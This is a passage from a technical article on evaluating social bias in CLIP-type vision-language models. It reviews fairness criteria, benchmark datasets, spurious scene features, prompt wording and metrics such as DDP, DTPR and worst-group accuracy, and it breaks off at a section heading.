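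A test for performance disparity would barely detect the problem. The collection contains no known terrorists, so there are no correct matches to find and equal opportunity cannot be computed. If the evaluator instead treats everyone as innocent, the search has wrongly returned 100 of about 7,750 Middle Eastern men and nobody else. Accuracy is then 98.7% for Middle Eastern men and 100% for the other groups, which looks excellent even though the page of results shows only one group.

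An evaluator can test for a spurious association by comparing a query's results with those of a neutral query, such as "a photo of a person". Azizi and colleagues use this kind of comparison to separate the effect of a word from any general tendency to favour some faces.

| Scheme | What the evaluator checks | Result that passes | Remedy it suggests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three questions | Share of each group returned | Equal shares | Balance the results |
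| So-B-IT | Race and gender of the top 100 | Equal numbers | Balance the results |
| Harmful-label indicator | Share of each group given a harmful label | None | Withhold the label |
| Stereotyping | Whether the results follow a stereotype | No such pattern | Balance the results |
| Demeaning | Whether the word is applied to any face | Never | Refuse the query |
| Performance disparity | Accuracy for each group | Equal, high accuracy | Little to correct |
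| Spurious association | Change from a neutral query | Same mix of groups | Break the link between word and group |

### Balancing the results or refusing the query

Balancing is easy to implement. Ali and colleagues test a method that adds each group's name to the query, runs the searches separately and returns equal numbers of results from each. For "terrorist", it would search for "a photo of a White terrorist", "a photo of a Black terrorist" and so on. The combined results would score well on both So-B-IT and demographic parity. But equal rates don't justify this label, just as they don't justify "criminal", so refusal is the better remedy.

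Refusal is harder to build, because a CLIP search always returns the most similar images. Azizi and colleagues' results suggest that showing nothing when the similarity is low would not work well. They tested CLIPSeg, a system built on CLIP that highlights the part of an image matching a text. Its confidence was a fairly good guide to whether an object was missing from the image, but was no better than chance at separating prompts it should refuse, such as "the criminal", from prompts for visible roles, such as "the police officer".

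They therefore trained SteerViT to refuse certain prompts. Refusal training alone barely changed its associations, and it still chose the Black woman as "the man" 69.9% of the time. When they also trained it to spread its attention evenly where a prompt gives no reason to prefer anyone, the figure fell to 29.4%. The combined version refused 99.8% of the sensitive words it had seen in training but only 62% of new ones. A developer who blocks "terrorist" should still test how the model ranks results without the filter, because users will type words the filter doesn't catch.

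Refusal can also cause harm. Azizi and colleagues' model learns to refuse "the Muslim", on the grounds that religion is not visible, but to answer "the Black person". On Katzman and colleagues' account, refusing could erase a religious group, while answering could reify a racial one. They observe that which risk is more serious can depend on how the system is used. A social media company might remove tags to avoid demeaning anyone, while a developer of image descriptions for blind people might consider erasure worse than an occasional wrong tag.

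### Naming harms and counting words

Harm typologies include harms that comparing rates between groups can miss. If a system tags a photograph of marching suffragists "people", "walking" and "street", every tag is correct, but Katzman and colleagues call the result erasure because the tags leave out why the women were marching. Someone who knows the history has to look at the photograph to notice this omission, because it would not show up as a gap between groups.

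This dependence on judgement makes the harms hard to score. Wang and colleagues searched 14,560 machine-written captions for demeaning words. They found seven captions when they counted only words whose every meaning was demeaning, 28 when they judged each word by its most common meaning, and 613 when they counted words with any demeaning meaning. One model could therefore look much better than another simply because two evaluators treated ambiguous words differently.

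So-B-IT avoids most of this difficulty. Anyone with the word list and the photographs can repeat the test, but the result depends on who chose the words. The religion category includes "mujahid" and "sharia" but not "crusader", so it can reveal some religious stereotypes and not others. A category's score is also an average over its words, so adding harmless words can make a model look fairer. The harmful-label indicator has the same weakness, since someone has to decide which animals and crimes to list.

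The two approaches work better together. Hamidieh and colleagues noticed that OpenCLIP returned few Black or Latino people for almost any word about behaviour, good or bad. Listed word by word, these results would look like many unrelated gaps. They recognised the pattern as possible erasure, because a system that rarely connects these groups with any human trait may also fail to describe them.

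## Choosing test images, group labels and prompts

A bias score depends on the test photographs as well as the words. Hausladen, Knott and colleagues (2024), in *Social perception of faces in a vision-language model*, ran one version of CLIP with the same character words on two popular collections of real faces. They measured bias with MaxSkew, which is 0 when every group has its target share of the top results and rises as one group exceeds its share. MaxSkew was 0.59 for race and 0.12 for gender on FairFace, and 0.31 for race and 0.26 for gender on UTKFace. Racial bias therefore looks about five times as large as gender bias on FairFace, but nearly equal to it on UTKFace. The collections differ in size and make-up, which may explain part of this discrepancy, but an evaluator who used only one of them would not see it. *From Global to Local* (2025) also concludes that measured social bias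 in CLIP depends on the data used to measure it.

### The main test sets

The sizes listed in this table for the four collections of whole scenes are those of the single-person subsets that Hirota, Hachiuma and colleagues used in *Bias in Gender Bias Benchmarks* (2025).

| Test set | Pictures | Size | Who supplied the group labels | Balance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FairFace | Cropped faces | 108,501 images | Annotators: gender, age, seven racial groups | Roughly equal by race and gender |
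| CelebA | Celebrity faces | About 200,000 images | Annotators: gender, among 40 yes-or-no attributes | Uneven (few blond men, for example) |
| COCO-gender | Everyday scenes | 4,724 images | Annotators: gender, lighter or darker skin | 33% women |
| PHASE | Captioned web images | 10,862 images | Annotators: gender, age, ethnicity and others | 37% women |
| MIAP | Everyday scenes | 5,960 images | Annotators: gender, age | 24% women |
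| FACET | People in 52 roles | 28,785 images | Annotators: gender, age, ten skin tones | 24% women |
| Casual Conversations v2 | Videos of people facing the camera | 26,467 videos of 5,567 people | The people themselves: gender, age. Annotators: skin tone | Seven countries |
| FHIBE | Photographs that people submitted of themselves | 10,318 images of 1,981 people | The people themselves: pronouns, age, ancestry | 45% from Africa, 41% from Asia and Oceania |

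FairFace is still a default choice. *Selective Test-Time Debiasing for CLIP via Reward Gating* (2026) uses it and UTKFace for its main fairness tests, with FACET as a check on unfamiliar data. Because FairFace is balanced, an evaluator can count how often each group appears in a page of results without correcting for group size. But a cropped face shows almost nothing about what the person is doing, so FairFace can test associations with words like "criminal" or "doctor" but not whether a model recognises doctors.

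*FACET* (Gustafson, Rolland and colleagues, 2023) was built for that second purpose. Trained annotators labelled people in roles such as nurse, gardener and skateboarder, so an evaluator has true labels and can compute equal opportunity. CLIP's recognition rate was 21.7 percentage points higher for dancers who looked female than for those who looked male, and 16.4 points higher for gardeners who looked male than for those who looked female. The licence forbids training on the annotations, so FACET can't be used to fit a debiasing method.

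CelebA also has ground-truth labels, but some, like those for necklaces, are unreliable. Gustafson and colleagues also object to its subjective and potentially harmful attributes, such as "attractive", "big lips" and "chubby".

Men outnumber women in all four scene collections, and evaluators usually correct this by sampling equal numbers of each, which leaves fewer images. A balanced sample of MIAP's single-person photographs contains at most 2,918 images, so a score based on the first 1,000 search results covers more than a third of them. The same score on FACET could cover as little as 7%, so the two scores are not directly comparable.

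Most of these pictures also come from the web, where CLIP-type models get their training data, so a model may have seen its test images before. For example, Garcia, Hirota and colleagues (2023), in *Uncurated Image-Text Datasets*, made PHASE by annotating part of Google Conceptual Captions, a widely used training dataset.

### Consent and variety

The videos in Casual Conversations were not scraped but filmed with participants' consent. *The Bias of Harmful Label Associations in Vision-Language Models* (Hazirbas, Sun and colleagues, 2024) used both versions of the dataset, more than 70,000 videos, and found that vision-language models were four to seven times more likely to give harmful labels to people with darker skin. The Chicago Face Database also has participants' consent and contains portraits first made for psychology research. Both datasets mostly show people's heads and shoulders,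 indoors, facing the camera. This uniformity makes comparisons cleaner, but the results are weak evidence of how a model behaves when searching an ordinary photo library.

*Fair human-centric image dataset for ethical AI benchmarking* (Xiang, Andrews and colleagues, 2025) introduces FHIBE, the newest consent-based set, with images collected from 81 countries and areas. Subjects can withdraw their pictures at any time. On a standard measure of visual variety, FHIBE scores 70, well above the second Casual Conversations set (42) but below FACET (94). The images cost about $10.75 each, plus roughly $450,000 in fixed costs. Payment also attracted fraud, and Xiang and colleagues removed 3,848 images because they suspected that the sender was not the person pictured.

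The choice of image collection can change which group a model appears to perform worse on. In tests of person detectors, results were better for lighter skin on FACET and for darker skin on FHIBE. Xiang and colleagues traced much of the variation in performance to how much of each body was visible. For one detector, they found no significant difference by skin tone when they compared only images showing most of the body. These were not CLIP models, but the problem isn't specific to detectors. If people with darker skin are partly hidden more often in one collection, an evaluator who doesn't account for this will record its effect as bias against darker skin.

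### Where the group labels come from

Labels of perceived gender can hide a model's errors. Xiang and colleagues used FHIBE's self-reported pronouns and found that CLIP often misgendered people whose hairstyle did not fit the stereotype, such as long-haired people who use "he". An annotator might make the same mistake from the same picture, and the model's output would then match the label and be counted as correct.

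Annotators agree much more about gender than about race. Girrbach and colleagues had two people label 648 images and measured their agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Kappa for race and ethnicity was 0.654. The annotators often disagreed about who was White, Latino or Middle Eastern, and about who was East Asian or Southeast Asian. A gap between two of those groups is therefore hard to interpret, because many people could have been labeled as either.

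Merging groups would raise agreement but hide differences inside the merged group. Hausladen and colleagues kept only Asian, Black and White faces, for example, so their results don't cover the Middle Eastern men whom CLIP returned for "terrorist" in Hamidieh and colleagues' tests. FACET records skin tone instead of race, on the grounds that race is not a visually salient category and that misclassifying people can distress them. Gustafson and colleagues warn that skin tone is not a proxy for race. It is also hard to judge, because lighting changes how it looks. FACET's annotators chose at least two neighbouring tones for each person, and the tone is still unknown for 37% of people.

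Finer categories leave fewer people in each group. FACET lets annotators record a gender presentation outside the binary, and 95 of its 50,000 people have that label. FHIBE offers six pronoun categories, but dividing it by age, pronoun, ancestry and skin tone produces 1,234 groups with a median of nine images. An evaluator can describe such groups honestly with a few examples, but a ranking of all 1,234 would mostly reflect noise.

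CLIP can be used to predict group labels, which removes the need for annotators. Ali and colleagues did this to fit debiasing methods, where rough labels may be good enough. Using CLIP's labels to score a model is circular. CLIP would label some long-haired men as women, and any bias against them would then count towards the wrong group. Its errors are also uneven across groups. When Xiang and colleagues gave CLIP both gender-neutral and gendered descriptions, it assigned a neutral one to 69% of people who use "he" and 38% of those who use "she".

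Using a separate classifier is less circular, but it can still confuse the person with the surroundings. Girrbach and colleagues' gender classifier sometimes relied on clothing when the person was mostly hidden.

### Guessing gender from the furniture

Images of whole scenes show more than people. Hirota and colleagues asked whether this other content is linked to gender in COCO-gender, FACET, MIAP and PHASE, and if so, whether it distorts bias scores.

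They first made several versions of each photograph, each keeping one kind of information. To isolate colour, they shrank the photograph to 8 × 8 pixels. For lighting, they kept only average brightness values on a similar grid. For objects, they replaced the picture with a list of the objects a detection program found in it, and for background, they blacked out the person. They then trained a classifier on each type of version to guess whether the photograph showed a man or a woman. With equal numbers of both, random guessing would be right 50% of the time.

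| Benchmark | Colour | Lighting | Objects | Background |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COCO-gender | 56.3% | 51.0% | 76.3% | 60.9% |
| FACET | 57.0% | 49.9% | 70.6% | 62.1% |
| MIAP | 57.5% | 51.7% | 73.3% | 58.3% |
| PHASE | 68.0% | 60.1% | 81.3% | 66.3% |

A list of detected objects was enough to guess gender correctly in 71–81% of cases. The detector can name thousands of kinds of objects, and the list may well include ties and handbags, so clothing could explain part of this accuracy. A tie could count as either context or part of looking like a man.

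Hirota and colleagues describe the problem with a causal diagram. *G* is the person's gender, *B* is a non-gender feature such as the background, and *O* is the model's output:

$$G \to O \qquad\text{and}\qquad G \to B \to O$$

An evaluator wants to measure the direct effect of gender on the model's output. But if the women in a collection appear in kitchens more often than the men, and the model links kitchens to "homemaker", a search for "homemaker" will return more women even if the model ignores gender completely. The link between gender and kitchens comes from the test set, not the model.

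To find out how much the second path matters, they altered the features and measured again. They shifted hues, changed brightness, blacked out 10%, 20% or 30% of the detected objects, or blurred everything except the person. People shown the most heavily altered images still agreed with the original gender label at least 99.5% of the time. With *M* for the bias score, the relative shift is

$$\Delta = 100 \times \left| \frac{M_{\text{original}} - M_{\text{altered}}}{M_{\text{original}}} \right|$$

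One study tested five CLIP-type models with 85 adjectives and 97 occupations, and computed MaxSkew over the first 1,000 results. Masking objects shifted the score by up to 25% (on FACET), and blurring backgrounds by up to 51% (on PHASE). Both maximums occurred with ViT-B/32, the smallest of the three standard CLIP models. Hue changes rarely shifted a score by more than 5%.

Brightness usually mattered even less. The larger shifts, up to 13%, were all on PHASE, which fits the theory fairly well because PHASE was the only benchmark where lighting predicted gender clearly better than chance.

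The results of individual searches could change almost completely. For "a photo of an unkind person", a light blur replaced nine of SigLIP's original top ten images. That doesn't by itself mean that the gender mix changed, since the new images could show as many men and women as the old ones.

The order of the models also changed, most of all on PHASE. These are the MaxSkew scores, multiplied by 100:

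| Model | Original | 30% of objects masked | Strong background blur |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-B/32 | 18.03 | 15.55 | 26.25 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | 18.47 | 15.14 | 21.84 |
| CoCa ViT-L/14 | 20.01 | 16.89 | 21.64 |
| CLIP ViT-H/14 | 20.50 | 17.26 | 21.79 |
| SigLIP | 20.60 | 20.80 | 24.85 |

Blurring the background moves ViT-B/32 from the least biased model to the most biased. The ranking changes less on COCO-gender. Two pairs of neighbouring models swap places under a strong blur, but one pair was only 0.15 apart before blurring, and SigLIP stays last throughout.

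### What the shifts can and cannot prove

Hirota and colleagues conclude that current evaluations often reflect spurious features "rather than gender bias". Their results show that the scores are fragile, but I don't think they support this stronger conclusion, mainly because of the raw scores.

Masking objects lowered the scores in 59 of the 60 combinations of model, benchmark and strength, as expected if surroundings were inflating them. But blurring backgrounds raised the scores in 59 of 60. One plausible explanation is that blurring leaves the model with little information except the person, so gender counts for more. In that case, scores from the original photographs understate the direct effect of gender.

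The largest shift in the study, from a MaxSkew of 0.18 to 0.26, means that the gender split in the results changes from roughly 60:40 to 65:35. The published figure of 51% is larger than the 46% calculated from the averaged scores, probably because it averages absolute shifts over separate samples or groups of prompts. With absolute values, positive and negative shifts can't cancel out, so random variation increases Δ.

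The score may also depend on how drastic each alteration is. The theoretical argument assumes that an alteration leaves the feature's overall distribution unchanged, in which case only features linked to gender should move the score. Blacking out objects breaks this assumption, because ordinary photographs don't contain black patches, and a model may respond oddly to them whatever they cover. As a rough check, colour and background predict gender about equally well in MIAP (57.5% and 58.3%), yet changing the hue moved ViT-L/14's score by about 1%, while blurring moved it by 18–22%. The link to gender can't explain that difference. A fairer control would black out random patches away from the objects.

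Hirota and colleagues kept whole scenes because deployed models process whole scenes. If a search for "nurse" in a picture library returns mostly women because the library's women are pictured in hospital wards, the user still sees mostly women, and the original score describes that outcome correctly. An altered test helps find the cause, which matters when a developer has to choose between changing the model and changing the collection. Masking the person and keeping the scene would isolate the effect of the surroundings more directly. Xiang and colleagues did this when they used CLIP to classify photographs as indoor or outdoor. Hiding the person improved CLIP's accuracy on indoor scenes and reduced it on outdoor ones, which suggests that CLIP treats a person as a sign of being outdoors. The effect was strongest for people of African ancestry.

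### Reporting sensitivity beside the score

Hirota and colleagues doubt that anyone can build a benchmark without spurious features, since nobody can label them all, and removing everything linked to gender would also remove useful information. They propose publishing Δ next to the bias score. This is sensible, but Δ is a percentage of the original score, so it becomes very large when that score is small. The study's tests of generative models measure the gap between how often a model answers "yes" to questions about men and to questions about women. For mPLUG-Owl3 on COCO-gender, a light blur moved this gap from 0.9 to 2.5 percentage points, which gave a Δ of 175%. Hirota and colleagues leave out cases where the original gap is below half a point, but a model just above that cutoff can still look very unstable.

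They also suggest a combined score, with a weight α for how much stability matters:

$$\beta = M \times (1 + \alpha\Delta)$$

With Δ written as a fraction, the original score cancels out of the second term, and the formula becomes

$$\beta = M_{\text{original}} + \alpha\,\lvert M_{\text{original}} - M_{\text{altered}}\rvert$$

The combined score is the bias plus α times the absolute shift. This avoids the problem with small denominators, but the score now depends on α, for which there is no principled value. For example, Hirota and colleagues consider a model with a gap of 0.05 and a Δ of 10% more reliably unbiased than one with a gap of 0.03 and a Δ of 50%. Their formula ranks the models this way only if α is greater than 2. At α = 1 the scores are 0.055 and 0.045, so the model they consider less reliable has the lower score. An evaluator would do better to print the original and altered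 scores side by side so that readers can see the size and direction of the change.

### Synthetic faces and edited photographs

An evaluator can also keep the surroundings the same and change the person. Hausladen and colleagues did this with CausalFace, a set of 18,000 artificial faces. An image generator produced 100 starting faces and made six versions of each, covering two genders and three races, with other features kept as similar as possible. It then varied age, smile, lighting and head position one at a time. Human raters checked that the changes had worked.

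Smiling affected CLIP's similarity scores between faces and character words more than age did, and lighting affected them about as much as age. Cropping photographs to the face therefore does not remove all spurious features. If the women in a collection smile more than the men, a search for "a friendly person" may return more women for that reason alone. Neither FairFace nor UTKFace labels expressions.

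Differences in method may explain why lighting mattered in CausalFace while Hirota and colleagues found that brightness hardly mattered. They made whole photographs slightly lighter or darker, whereas CausalFace moves the light source around the face. Hirota and colleagues also measured the gender mix of search results, which need not change if the lighting affects men and women alike.

The controlled faces showed patterns that were hard to see in real photographs. Among the six groups, CLIP rated frowning Black women lowest for competence and smiling Black women highest. Its rating of Black women's competence also fell steeply with age. That trend was not evident in FairFace or UTKFace, probably because expression, pose and lighting varied too much.

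Artificial faces also have weaknesses. CausalFace has small differences in brightness between groups, varies age for only one expression, and shows no bodies or scenes. Hausladen and colleagues tested only one CLIP model. A more serious concern is that the generator determines what a "Black woman" or an "Asian man" looks like. Image generators are trained on much the same web images as CLIP, and Hirota and colleagues avoided them because they carry stereotypes and may change several features when prompted to change one.

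*Measuring Social Bias in Vision-Language Models with Face-Only Counterfactuals from Real Photos* (2026) reduces the generator's role by starting from real photographs of people at work and editing only the face. It repeats part of the test with a second company's image editor, and recalculates the results leaving out each source photograph in turn. In its multiple-choice test of generative models, differences in the average answer were sometimes too small to distinguish from zero, but differences in the overall spread of answers were large enough to do so. Agreement between the two editors is reassuring, though both could share a stereotype. Editing only the face can also produce someone whose hands or hair no longer match it.

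Counterfactual test images are better for showing that a model responds to apparent race or gender, while real scenes are better for estimating what users of a particular collection will see.

### Wording the prompts

A template can favour some groups before the evaluator adds any loaded word. With neutral prompts such as "a photo of a person", Hausladen and colleagues found that CLIP gave Asian women higher similarities than every other group and Black men lower ones. In a search, that head start carries over to "a photo of a friendly person". They therefore subtracted the neutral similarity for each image *i*:

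$$\Delta\cos = \cos(i, \text{“a photo of a friendly person”}) - \cos(i, \text{“a photo of a person”})$$

The subtraction removes something that users would experience, though, because a real search engine ranks by the unadjusted similarity. Both versions are worth reporting.

Naming a group in the template has a larger effect, and a template with no racial term is not equally neutral for all groups. For White faces in FairFace, CLIP ranked the plain "person" wording above one that specified "White" 54% of the time. For Black and Asian faces, it ranked the plain wording above one that specified their race only about 4% of the time.

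Evaluators usually use several templates to limit the effect of an odd one. Hausladen and colleagues averaged over four, and *Biases Propagate in Encoder-based Vision-Language Models* (2025) averages over six. Xiang and colleagues wrote four descriptions for each label but used only the one that matched best, so a single odd wording can more easily determine the result. Averaging makes a score steadier but doesn't show how much scores varied between templates. Publishing the lowest and highest template scores would show this range and require no extra computation.

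Direct measurements of how rewording prompts affects bias come from generative models. *Benchmarking Bias Mitigation Toward Fairness Without Harm from Vision to LVLMs* tried two paraphrases of its instructions on three tasks, for example changing "Is the person in the photo wavy-haired?" to "Classify hair texture as wavy or non-wavy". Gaps between groups stayed broadly similar in most cases, with a few large exceptions, such as Qwen2.5-VL on CelebA. This is weak evidence at best that CLIP is robust to rewording, because a language model can treat two phrasings as the same question, while CLIP produces a different text embedding for each.

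The choice of adjectives can change the finding. Hausladen and colleagues took their words from two social psychology theories that describe a similar trait. One theory calls it competence and uses words like "intelligent" and "skilled". The other calls it agency and uses "powerful", "wealthy" and "dominating". "Confident" appears in both lists. As Black women's faces aged, their agency score fell and then rose again, but their competence score only fell. An evaluator who used only the competence words would report that CLIP rates older Black women as less capable, while one who used only the agency words might report a recovery in old age.

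## Measuring bias in zero-shot classification

After choosing a criterion, photographs and a template, the evaluator writes a list of labels, has the model pick one for each photograph, and compares how often each group received each label.

### Three scores

Demographic disparity (DDP) is the largest gap between groups in the rate of receiving a label. Let $Z_i$ be the set of photographs of group *i*, and let $f(x)=1$ mean that the model gives photograph *x* the label. The group's rate $r_i$ is the share of its photographs that get the label, and Ali and colleagues define DDP as the largest difference between any two rates:

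$$r_i = \frac{|\{x\in Z_i : f(x)=1\}|}{|Z_i|}, \qquad \mathrm{DDP} = \max_{i,j}\,|r_i - r_j|$$

DDP runs from 0 to 1 and needs no true labels, so it can be used for subjective labels. For two genders, it is the difference between two rates. For FairFace's seven racial categories, it is the largest of 21 pairwise differences, which chance variation alone tends to increase. A DDP for race is therefore not directly comparable with a DDP for gender.

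True-positive-rate disparity (DTPR) makes the same comparison among people whom the label truly fits. With $Z_i^+$ for those members of group *i* and $t_i$ for the share of them that the model recognises,

$$t_i = \frac{|\{x\in Z_i^+ : f(x)=1\}|}{|Z_i^+|}, \qquad \mathrm{DTPR} = \max_{i,j}\,|t_i - t_j|$$

Worst-group accuracy (WGA), the lowest accuracy in any subgroup defined by true label and attribute together, is a level, not a gap, so higher is better. If $D_g$ contains the images in subgroup *g* with their true labels *y*,

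$$\mathrm{WGA} = \min_{g}\;\frac{1}{|D_g|}\sum_{(x,y)\in D_g}\mathbb{1}[f(x)=y]$$

### An example with glasses

Suppose a test set shows 100 men, of whom 20 wear glasses, and 100 women, of whom 40 do. Here are three classifiers that could label them:

| Classifier | Men labelled "glasses" | Women labelled "glasses" | DDP | DTPR | WGA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 20, all correctly | 40, all correctly | 0.20 | 0 | 100% |
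| Equal numbers | 30, of whom 20 correctly | 30, all correctly | 0 | 0.25 | 75% |
| Every man | 100, of whom 20 correctly | 40, all correctly | 0.60 | 0 | 0% |

The perfect classifier has a DDP of 0.2 because more of the women than the men wear glasses. The second classifier has a DDP of 0, but it finds all 20 men with glasses and only 30 of the 40 women, so its DTPR is 1 − 0.75 = 0.25. An evaluator who used DDP instead of DTPR would prefer the second classifier to the perfect one.

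The third classifier wrongly applies the label to 80 men and no women, yet its DTPR is a perfect 0 because DTPR excludes false positives. That may be tolerable when the label is "glasses", but when it is "criminal", the false positives are the harm. DTPR would be the same whether the model applied that label to none of the innocent men or all of them.

With only two labels, an evaluator can cover both kinds of error by reporting DTPR for each label. Unlike DDP, DTPR depends on which label the evaluator counts. For the label "no glasses", the second classifier is right about 70 of the 80 men and all 60 women, which gives a DTPR of 0.125. This is also the gap in false positive rates for "glasses".

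If nothing in a set of face images marks anyone as an offender, every "criminal" label is a false positive. DDP then measures the gap in false positive rates between groups, which is the relevant error, but it still falls to 0 if the model labels everyone "criminal". The evaluator therefore has to report each group's rate alongside the gap.

### Averages and thresholds

Some papers average the gaps over many labels instead of taking the largest one. For each of FACET's 52 roles, *Bias Is a Subspace, Not a Coordinate* (2025) measures the gap between two groups in how often the model assigns that role, then averages the 52 gaps. Because each person receives exactly one role, the gaps can't add up to more than 2, and the average can't exceed 2/52, or about 0.04. A score of 0.02 is therefore about half the maximum, though it would look negligible beside a DDP of 0.2. The formula also doesn't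 use people's true roles, which FACET records, so a perfect model would score above 0 if FACET's gardeners were mostly men.

Giving each photograph its most similar label also sets a decision boundary, which can be in the wrong place. *Benchmarking CLIP for Zero-Shot Face and Periocular Gender Estimation* (Alonso-Fernandez, Hernandez-Diaz et al., 2026) used CLIP to label people in 11,299 photographs as male or female. CLIP was right 95.5% of the time with the whole face, but with only the area around the eyes, it chose "male" far too often. Moving the threshold removed much of this bias and brought accuracy to 85.3%. A classifier trained on CLIP's embeddings did only slightly better, at 86.2%, so the embeddings already held most of the usable information and the boundary caused most of the bias. An evaluator who finds a large gap should check whether a different threshold closes it before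 concluding that the model can't distinguish the cases.

### The original CLIP audit

Radford and colleagues ran the first harmful-label test of CLIP and published it with the model. They used 10,000 FairFace photographs and 21 labels. Fourteen labels combined a race with a gender, four were non-human ("animal", "gorilla", "chimpanzee" and "orangutan"), and three concerned crime ("thief", "criminal" and "suspicious person").

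CLIP gave 4.9% of the faces a non-human label. The rate was 14.4% for Black faces and below 8% for every other group. It gave crime labels to 16.5% of men and 9.8% of women, a DDP of about 0.07. The gap by race was much larger, ranging from 24.9% of White faces and 24.4% of Indian faces to 1.3% of East Asian faces, with Black faces in between at 16.4%.

That order is unexpected, since several later audits found crime labels more often on Black faces than on White ones. Competition from the other fourteen labels may explain it. Captions seldom mention that someone is White, so "White man" may be a weak match even for a photo of a White man, and "criminal" would then need less similarity to outscore it. The audit included no generic label such as "person", which might have scored higher than "criminal".

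The results by age gave the clearest evidence that the choice of labels affects the results of the test. Young people received harmful labels most often, so the researchers added the label "child" and ran the test again. The table shows how many faces in each age group received any crime-related or non-human label.

| Age | Original labels | With "child" added |
|---|---|---|
| 3–9 | 35.0% | 4.3% |
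| 10–19 | 29.5% | 14.7% |
| 20–29 | 16.3% | 15.0% |
| 50–59 | 19.1% | 18.6% |
| Over 70 | 10.4% | 9.4% |

The model, the photographs and the harmful labels were the same in both runs. Among people aged three and over, DDP fell from 0.25 to 0.14, and the group with the highest rate changed from young children to people in their fifties. The first result shows a real risk, because a developer could easily write a label list without "child". But neither column gives a general rate at which CLIP applies harmful labels to children, because that rate depends on the label list.

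The cut-off for displaying labels also changes which biases appear. In a test on photographs of members of the US Congress, researchers kept every occupation label whose probability passed a threshold. At 4%, the top labels for both genders included "lawmaker" and "legislator". At 0.5%, "nanny" and "housekeeper" began to appear for women, and "prisoner" and "mobster" for men. A photo application that displays only its most confident labels would hide these associations, but one that indexes every plausible label for search would expose them.

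Later models can pass one part of this audit and fail another. *DataComp* (2023) repeated the test on models trained on its own filtered web data, and they gave non-human labels to at most 0.1% of any group. But the same family of models classified 20.7% of the Black men, 19.3% of the East Asian men and 17% of the Southeast Asian men in FairFace as female.

Translating the labels can also change the result. *Breaking Language Barriers or Reinforcing Bias?* (2025) tested multilingual CLIP-type models and found larger gaps between groups on crime labels than in the English baseline, for every model and every language. In Spanish, one model's racial gap was 3.39, against 0.26 for its baseline, on a scale where 0 means no gap. That model matched images with Spanish text better than the baseline did, so an evaluator who checked only accuracy would have recommended it.

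### ImageNet's labels on human faces

Hazirbas and colleagues used ImageNet's 1,000 labels, plus "people" and "face", instead of writing their own list of alternatives. They applied these labels to faces cropped from the Casual Conversations videos, averaging over the 80 standard prompt templates. They counted 20 labels as harmful: 18 kinds of ape or monkey, plus "pig" and "cockroach". A face counted as harmfully labelled if most of the model's top five labels were among those 20.

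For the newer version of the dataset, the average rate of harmful labels across models was 72.9% for people with the darkest skin tone and 21.6% for people with lighter skin. CLIP ViT-B/32 gave harmful labels to 57.5% of women and 27.5% of men. The gender gap was reversed for BLIP-2, which is also trained to write captions and gave harmful labels to 33.6% of women and 45.7% of men. Of the 5,566 participants, 245 received harmful labels in every one of their videos.

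These rates are many times higher than the 4.9% in the original audit, and the scoring rule probably accounts for much of the difference. The rule considers a model's top five labels, but only two of the 1,002 labels, "face" and "people", plainly describe a human face. Even if those two rank first and second, three places remain, and 18 of the other labels name animals whose faces resemble ours. A face can therefore count as harmfully labelled even when the model's first choice was correct. The test is realistic in that products sometimes display five labels, but it's a poor estimate of how often CLIP mistakes a person for an animal.

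The label list doesn't explain the gap between skin tones, because the models chose from the same list for everyone. Harmful labels were much rarer when people wore masks. Hazirbas and colleagues take this as a sign that the models rely on features around the mouth and nose.

The study also weighted each harmful label by the model's confidence. Larger CLIP models did not consistently give harmful labels more often than smaller ones, but they gave them with more confidence. BLIP-2's confidence was lower than every CLIP model's. A developer who hides low-confidence labels would therefore remove more of BLIP-2's harmful labels than CLIP's.

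### Ratios and differences

Hazirbas and colleagues conclude from ratios that BLIP-2's disparity between skin tones is more than twice as bad as CLIP's. BLIP-2 gave harmful labels to 44.5% of people with the darkest skin and 6.7% of people with lighter skin, a ratio of nearly seven, compared with 3.4 for the averages across models. But BLIP-2's gap is 38 percentage points and the average gap is 51, so BLIP-2 is the better model when judged by DDP. It also gave harmful labels to a smaller share of both groups than the average model did.

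When a label is rare, a ratio can turn a small difference between groups into a large bias score. *Data Matters Most* (Al Sahili, Patras and Purver, 2025) measures the relative gap between two groups. If a model labels 12% of one group and 8% of another as criminals, the score is 0.5, because the first rate is 50% higher. On FairFace, the gender gap for crime labels was 0.23 for the larger of two OpenAI CLIP models and 2.65 for an OpenCLIP model of the same size trained on two billion image-text pairs. The OpenCLIP score is more than eleven times as high, but that model gave crime labels to only 3% of faces, compared with 13% for CLIP. With equal numbers of men and women, these figures imply a difference of roughly three percentage points for both models.

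Researchers can validly report the gap in harm between groups as a ratio, which shows how unevenly the harm falls, or as a difference, which shows how many more people in one group suffer it. Al Sahili and colleagues publish the overall rate beside the relative gap, so readers can calculate both.

### Gaps in accuracy and in confidence

Bias can also affect harmless labels. *Vision-Language Models Performing Zero-Shot Tasks Exhibit Disparities Between Gender Groups* (Hall, Gustafson and colleagues, 2023) tests whether CLIP recognises an object equally well when a man or a woman is in the picture. It uses 25,215 everyday photographs from the Visual Genome dataset and 408 concepts, each with at least 50 pictures per gender.

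A photograph can contain many objects, so picking a single best label is unsuitable. Hall and colleagues used average precision, which needs no threshold. For each concept, they ranked the photographs of men by similarity to the concept's name and scored how highly the photographs containing it ranked relative to the rest. They then did the same for the photographs of women and compared the two scores.

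CLIP recognised neckties better in pictures of men, and many other concepts also had a large gap favouring either men or women. Averaged over all concepts, the scores for men and women were close because gaps in opposite directions cancelled out. The researchers repeated the test on a second dataset, COCO, to check that the gaps weren't specific to the first. For 20 objects, CLIP's gap exceeded five points in the same direction in both datasets.

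Some of these gaps come from the annotations. Hall and colleagues found that annotators had used "necktie" for halter swimsuits, which tie at the neck and which women wear more often. A model that recognises only ordinary neckties will then look worse at recognising women's neckties. Average precision also depends on how common an object is, because a random ranking scores about the same as the object's share of the photographs. If men in the collection wear ties more often, this random baseline is higher for men. Evaluators can avoid this by sampling the same share of positive examples for each gender.

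The second test measured calibration, which is how closely a model's confidence matches its accuracy. A well-calibrated model is right 70% of the time when its confidence is 70%. When calibration differs by gender, a single confidence cut-off affects men and women differently. Hall and colleagues found such differences for many concepts in Detic and LSeg, two systems built on CLIP that locate objects in pictures. These results apply to those systems rather than to CLIP itself. CLIP's similarity scores aren't probabilities, and the softmax function can convert them into probabilities only when exactly one label is correct. An evaluator could still test CLIP's calibration for each group on such a task, like a choice between "glasses" and "no glasses".

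### What predicts a model's score

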